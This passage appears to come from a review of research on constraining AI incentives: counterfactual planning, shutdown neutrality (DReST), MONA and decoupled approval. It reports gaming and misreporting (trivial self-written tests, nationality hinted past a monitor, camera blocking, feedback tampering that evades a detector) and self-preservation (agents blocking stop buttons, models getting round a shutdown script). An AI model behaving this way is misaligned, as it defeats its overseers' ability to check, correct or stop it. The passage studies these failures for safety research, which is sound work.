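Holtman also prefers to say that such methods "suppress" an incentive, because other incentives may lead to the same behaviour. In another of his examples, suppression changes which posts an agent offers. A site offers a reader up to five posts in a row, each linked from the one before. She follows a link to a cat post half the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time, but once she has read one panda post, she follows every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 2 clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts.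 An agent that ignores her change of mind expects only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it offers her cats. But if the site has only panda posts, she will become fond of pandas however the agent calculates its expected clicks.

### Planning in an altered world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman builds agents on this principle. Each agent acts in a "learning world", which may be the real one, and records what happens. It uses these records to construct a "planning world", a model that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate in some respect. The agent works out which action would be best in the planning world and then takes that action in the learning world.

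One of these agents has a terminal through which people can correct its reward function. They might first reward it for the number of smiling people, and later exclude people who have taken drugs that make them smile. Suppose the current reward function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use its time to enter a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at the next step.

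If the planning world is accurate, the agent enters the new function. The reward is so large that the agent would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's altered planning world, every future reward depends on the function now in the terminal. Entering a new function would mean making 10 fewer paperclips for no gain, so the agent makes the paperclips. This design is the earlier one in which an agent judges the future by its present reward function and ignores later changes to it.

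Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a variable if its expected utility in the planning world would be the same whatever process determined that variable. The agent above is indifferent to all future signals from its terminal. According to Holtman, it behaves exactly like an agent from his earlier work that used a complicated balancing term, so balancing and rerouting arrows can sometimes produce the same behaviour. The diagram lets designers see why the agent is indifferent without working through a dense proof.

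But the agent is indifferent only to the signal. The terminal itself contains metal and spare parts, which the agent could use to make more paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and supply scrap nearby that is easier for the agent to get. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this makes the terminal more stable. The protection depends on the layout of the site and on the agent's model representing that layout correctly.

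Another of Holtman's agents plans as if its stop button did nothing. It has no direct incentive to block access to the button, but it may have an indirect one. For example, it might consider threatening people to make them produce paperclips, and its model may predict that threats work better if it blocks access first. Holtman adds an automatic switch that stops the agent when its expected utility rises above a set limit. A plan for coercion with very high expected utility could trip this switch before the agent takes the first step, but one with lower expected utility might not.

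The altered model can also create new conflicts. In one of Holtman's earlier simulations, the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. Taylor's agent expected people to bomb it for much the same reason. Holtman concludes that no single mechanism will remove all risk, and recommends using several independent ones, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once.

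### What designers have to know

A causal constraint works only if the designers protect the right variables, including any close proxies, and leave no path out of their graph. They also need a default course for the protected variables and some reason to think those variables are stable. Expectation constraints require less causal knowledge, but they differ in how they treat accidents.

| | Balancing two utilities | Unriggable learning process | Path-specific objective |
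|---|---|---|---|
| What designers single out | An event, such as a button press | The process that determines the agent's goal | The delicate state and its proxies |
| Causal graph | Not needed to state the constraint | Not needed to state the constraint | Needed, with no relevant path missing |
| What someone must estimate | Expected utility with and without the event | The expected goal under every policy | The default course, and the reward each action would bring given that course |
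| Accidental influence | Possible | Possible, but can't change the average | Possible |

Balancing requires the least knowledge, because designers can apply it to a utility function they don't understand. But it changes only what the agent gains from an event, so it offers no more protection against accidents than a path-specific objective does. A balanced agent may accidentally block its own shutdown while doing something else.

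An unriggable process must meet its condition under every policy, including careless and random ones. In this one respect, the expectation constraint is stricter than the path-specific objective, which restricts the agent's reasons for acting but not its effects. It is looser in individual cases, where the agent can still exchange one goal for another. An uninfluenceable process prevents changes both in expectation and in individual cases, but only because the goal is a fact that the agent cannot alter. Designers can't make a user's opinions such a fact, because the posts she reads will keep affecting them.

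Designers can't determine from a graph alone which variables deserve protection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has more energy she is glad of them and would want them even when she is tired. This example has the same mathematical structure as the paper's earlier example of Bob, who doesn't want conspiracy theories until he comes to believe them. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would object to a system that converts Bob. If the designers classify Diana's wish to be left alone as delicate, the trainer has no incentive to change it. If they don't, they have to decide how much nudging is acceptable.

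## What happens when such constraints are trained into learning systems?

The proofs so far concern agents that maximise whatever function their designers write down. Training instead scores a system's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the resulting model contains no explicit statement of its goal. Designers can therefore include a constraint in the score without knowing whether it has become part of the model's goal. Researchers have trained systems with constraints on probabilities and on causal paths, mostly in small games and grids and more recently in language models.

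### Choosing the shutdown time at random

Thornley wants agents with no preference about how long they run. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents towards this with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agents collect coins on a grid, where a button delays their shutdown. Each agent goes through the same grid many times but can't remember its earlier runs. In run i, a coin of value c earns

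λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the longer of two lengths in its first two runs. In the third run, it can earn at most 0.9 by choosing the longer length again, or about 1.11 by choosing the shorter one. An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting all it can.

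DReST constrains a probability, and an agent can satisfy that constraint perfectly while changing its own shutdown time. On a grid with a coin worth 2 in short runs and one worth 4 in long runs, the ideal DReST agent half the time presses the button that delays shutdown, and it averages 3. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 4. Protection is supposed to come from a further property called Neutrality. An agent that doesn't mind how long it runs shouldn't give anything up to change the odds of a short or long run.

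Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 variants of grids they had never seen. With each of two standard learning algorithms, DReST agents collected about 74% of the coins available at the length they had chosen, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents, which were rewarded for coins alone. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing both equally often. The ordinary agents scored 0. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

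The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model and offered it the chance to influence a human overseer and run for longer. It did so on 47% of prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained on coins alone. But there were only two options, so a model that had only learned to choose at random would also have done so about 50% of the time.

An expanded version of the study on LessWrong, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, addresses this doubt with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were fine-tuned on 2,048 prompts that each offered a good and a bad option for a short run and for a long one. The probability of choosing a long option fell from 99.5% before training to 48.7% afterwards for Qwen, and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. Both models almost always chose the better option for a given length.

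The test of Neutrality used 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. A model could make a longer run more likely in exchange for a lower score at every length, and this trade raised its expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which influencing it was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

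Random choice alone would have moved these averages towards 50%, and both ended well below that. Even so, a Qwen model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would give something up to influence its shutdown three times in ten.

In a control test, influencing the shutdown raised the score at every length, and the trained Qwen model favoured doing so. Neutrality allows this, just as it allows an agent to manage the news by arranging to be shut down after bad luck. None of the tests gave the models a chance to make such an arrangement. In a comment under the post, a defender of the method concedes that it doesn't guarantee anything about subagents, because an agent would create them if this looked good enough at every length. The defender adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

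### Approval in place of later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) constrain a path instead, using a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to weaken a check in one step and exploit that in a later one, a pattern they call multi-step reward hacking. MONA credits an action only with the reward at its own step, plus an approval score from an overseer who judges how useful the action will be later.

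In a causal influence diagram, ordinary training contains the path

action → resulting state → later states → later rewards

MONA no longer counts later rewards as utility for the current action, so the causal path through those rewards no longer leads to the agent's utility. By the graph criterion for instrumental control incentives, the agent has an incentive to control only the state it produces immediately and the reward and approval for that step. Its actions still affect later states as much as before, and it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

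The experiments compared MONA with ordinary training on the same rewards, in settings where a two-part trick was available.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld.

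In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from that summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored well above this by learning to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries.

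To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score, already close to 0.4, hardly moved. So in this case they checked the protected influence directly, in a model that could have exerted it.

The third setting is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the contrast between the two methods, with ordinary training leading to this trick in 91.5% of cases and MONA leading to it in none.

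### How the path comes back, and what cutting it costs

The result depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its own later self, but it could still influence the frozen copy, and it learned to hint at nationality again:

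summary → frozen model's decision → approval

Approval has to rest on whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand, which limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do from the resulting state onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent gets no credit for a brilliant plan whose point the overseer can't see. Their example is the 37th move in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that top players at first took for a blunder.

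The newer study of the camera grid, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, found that with an ideal overseer, the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. With the best overseer that the researchers had trained from data, the agent still never blocked the camera to cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Most of the safety in that run came from the agent getting little done. These were small pilot runs, and the paper attributes the result to too little optimisation.

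MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. And an agent may set up a longer trick by accident if the first move earns approval for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such tricks, but they could not prove that it won't happen. Like path-specific objectives, their method thus relies on the world being stable.

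### Honesty learned in a game without an audience

Earlier experiments used path-specific objectives to train agents not to deceive. Sahbane and colleagues taught a weak signaller to retreat instead of bluffing by cutting the causal arrow from its move to the other player's decision. They did this by drawing that decision, during training, from a fixed distribution that did not depend on the signal.

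In the real game, the arrow is restored because the other player sees the signaller's move and responds to it. The signaller can therefore bluff, but it has had no practice in benefiting from it. Sahbane and colleagues checked the resulting policies for deception, but they tested small agents in games with only a few moves, after the agents had stopped learning. A system that kept learning from real games would soon learn that bluffing increases its reward.

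### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval, an older method than MONA, also has the agent learn from approval one step at a time, but it deals with tampering within a single step. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from its current policy. The agent carries out one and asks its supervisor about the other, and the feedback changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

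Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives at that step. If the feedback is about the action taken, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent instead draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the extra 10 arrives half the time whichever action it asks about. Feedback then averages 6 for working and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

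Drawing the two actions separately prevents an action from influencing its own score. The proof, however, concerns only the expected change in the policy. The corruption drops out of that expectation because the two actions are independent, so the covariance between the corruption and the action under review is zero. Expectation constraints usually leave this covariance free, but here the designers fixed it through the way training draws its samples.

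Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, so an agent can alter the feedback by pushing the blocks.

| What the agent learns from | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, minus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
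| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the blocks can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Learning from approval one step at a time accounted for most of the reduction in tampering. Agents trained this way threw a block when they came across one on the way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, and with a second learning algorithm it cut tampering from 26% to 12%. In the bottom row, an agent that could gain nothing from the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes as a side effect.

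The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

The test was favourable in one respect, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts all feedback equally. Suppose instead that tampering persuades the supervisor to approve of tampering, adding 10 only when the agent asks about that action. In the example, tampering then averages 5 and working averages 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Working averages more only if the agent already tampers less than one time in ten. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, and suggest that the method may still work where such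 tampering is rare.

### From the reward to the learned goal

The learning algorithm can change how often an agent tampers, even when the objective stays the same. One of Uesato and colleagues' two algorithms, a form of Q-learning, needs a correction because it updates its estimates for some actions more often than for others. Without the correction, the agent receives the same feedback but tampers in 19% of episodes instead of 12%. In one example they give, it settles permanently on tampering. They therefore analyse the learning process itself rather than assuming that the agent maximises the function its designers wrote. Their analysis doesn't establish how a trained agent behaves in situations unlike its training.

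In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still left it out and went on hinting. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training began, and so rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned it reward.

The two language models trained with DReST differ in a similar way. Both score almost perfectly on the behaviour that the reward targets. But when influencing the shutdown raises the score at every length, Qwen tends to do it and Llama tends not to. Llama seems to have learned something closer to "leave the shutdown alone". Many people would prefer that lesson, but the theory describes a different one, and the models' scores on the original task could not have revealed the difference.

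How a model responds to a request to shut down also depends heavily on wording. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models solving maths problems learned that a script would soon switch them off. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script 88% to 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. These models had not been specially trained to be neutral about shutdown, and a few sentences changed their behaviour more than DReST changed that of Qwen or Llama. A low rate of avoiding shutdown on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference.

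Thornley expects indifference to run length to be easier to instil than good values, partly because trainers can easily see how long a run lasts. *Towards shutdownable agents* leaves the comparison to future work.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA's objective can undo an existing habit. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the trick out of it in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. But this agent performed the trick constantly, and each time the training gave it less credit than the intended behaviour. A goal that seldom affects behaviour during training is harder to train out. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" of its own may pursue tricks that its training never rewarded. If the loan model had already been set on favouring Welsh applicants, MONA would not have rewarded it for hinting at nationality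 in a summary, but would have penalised it only if the monitor noticed.
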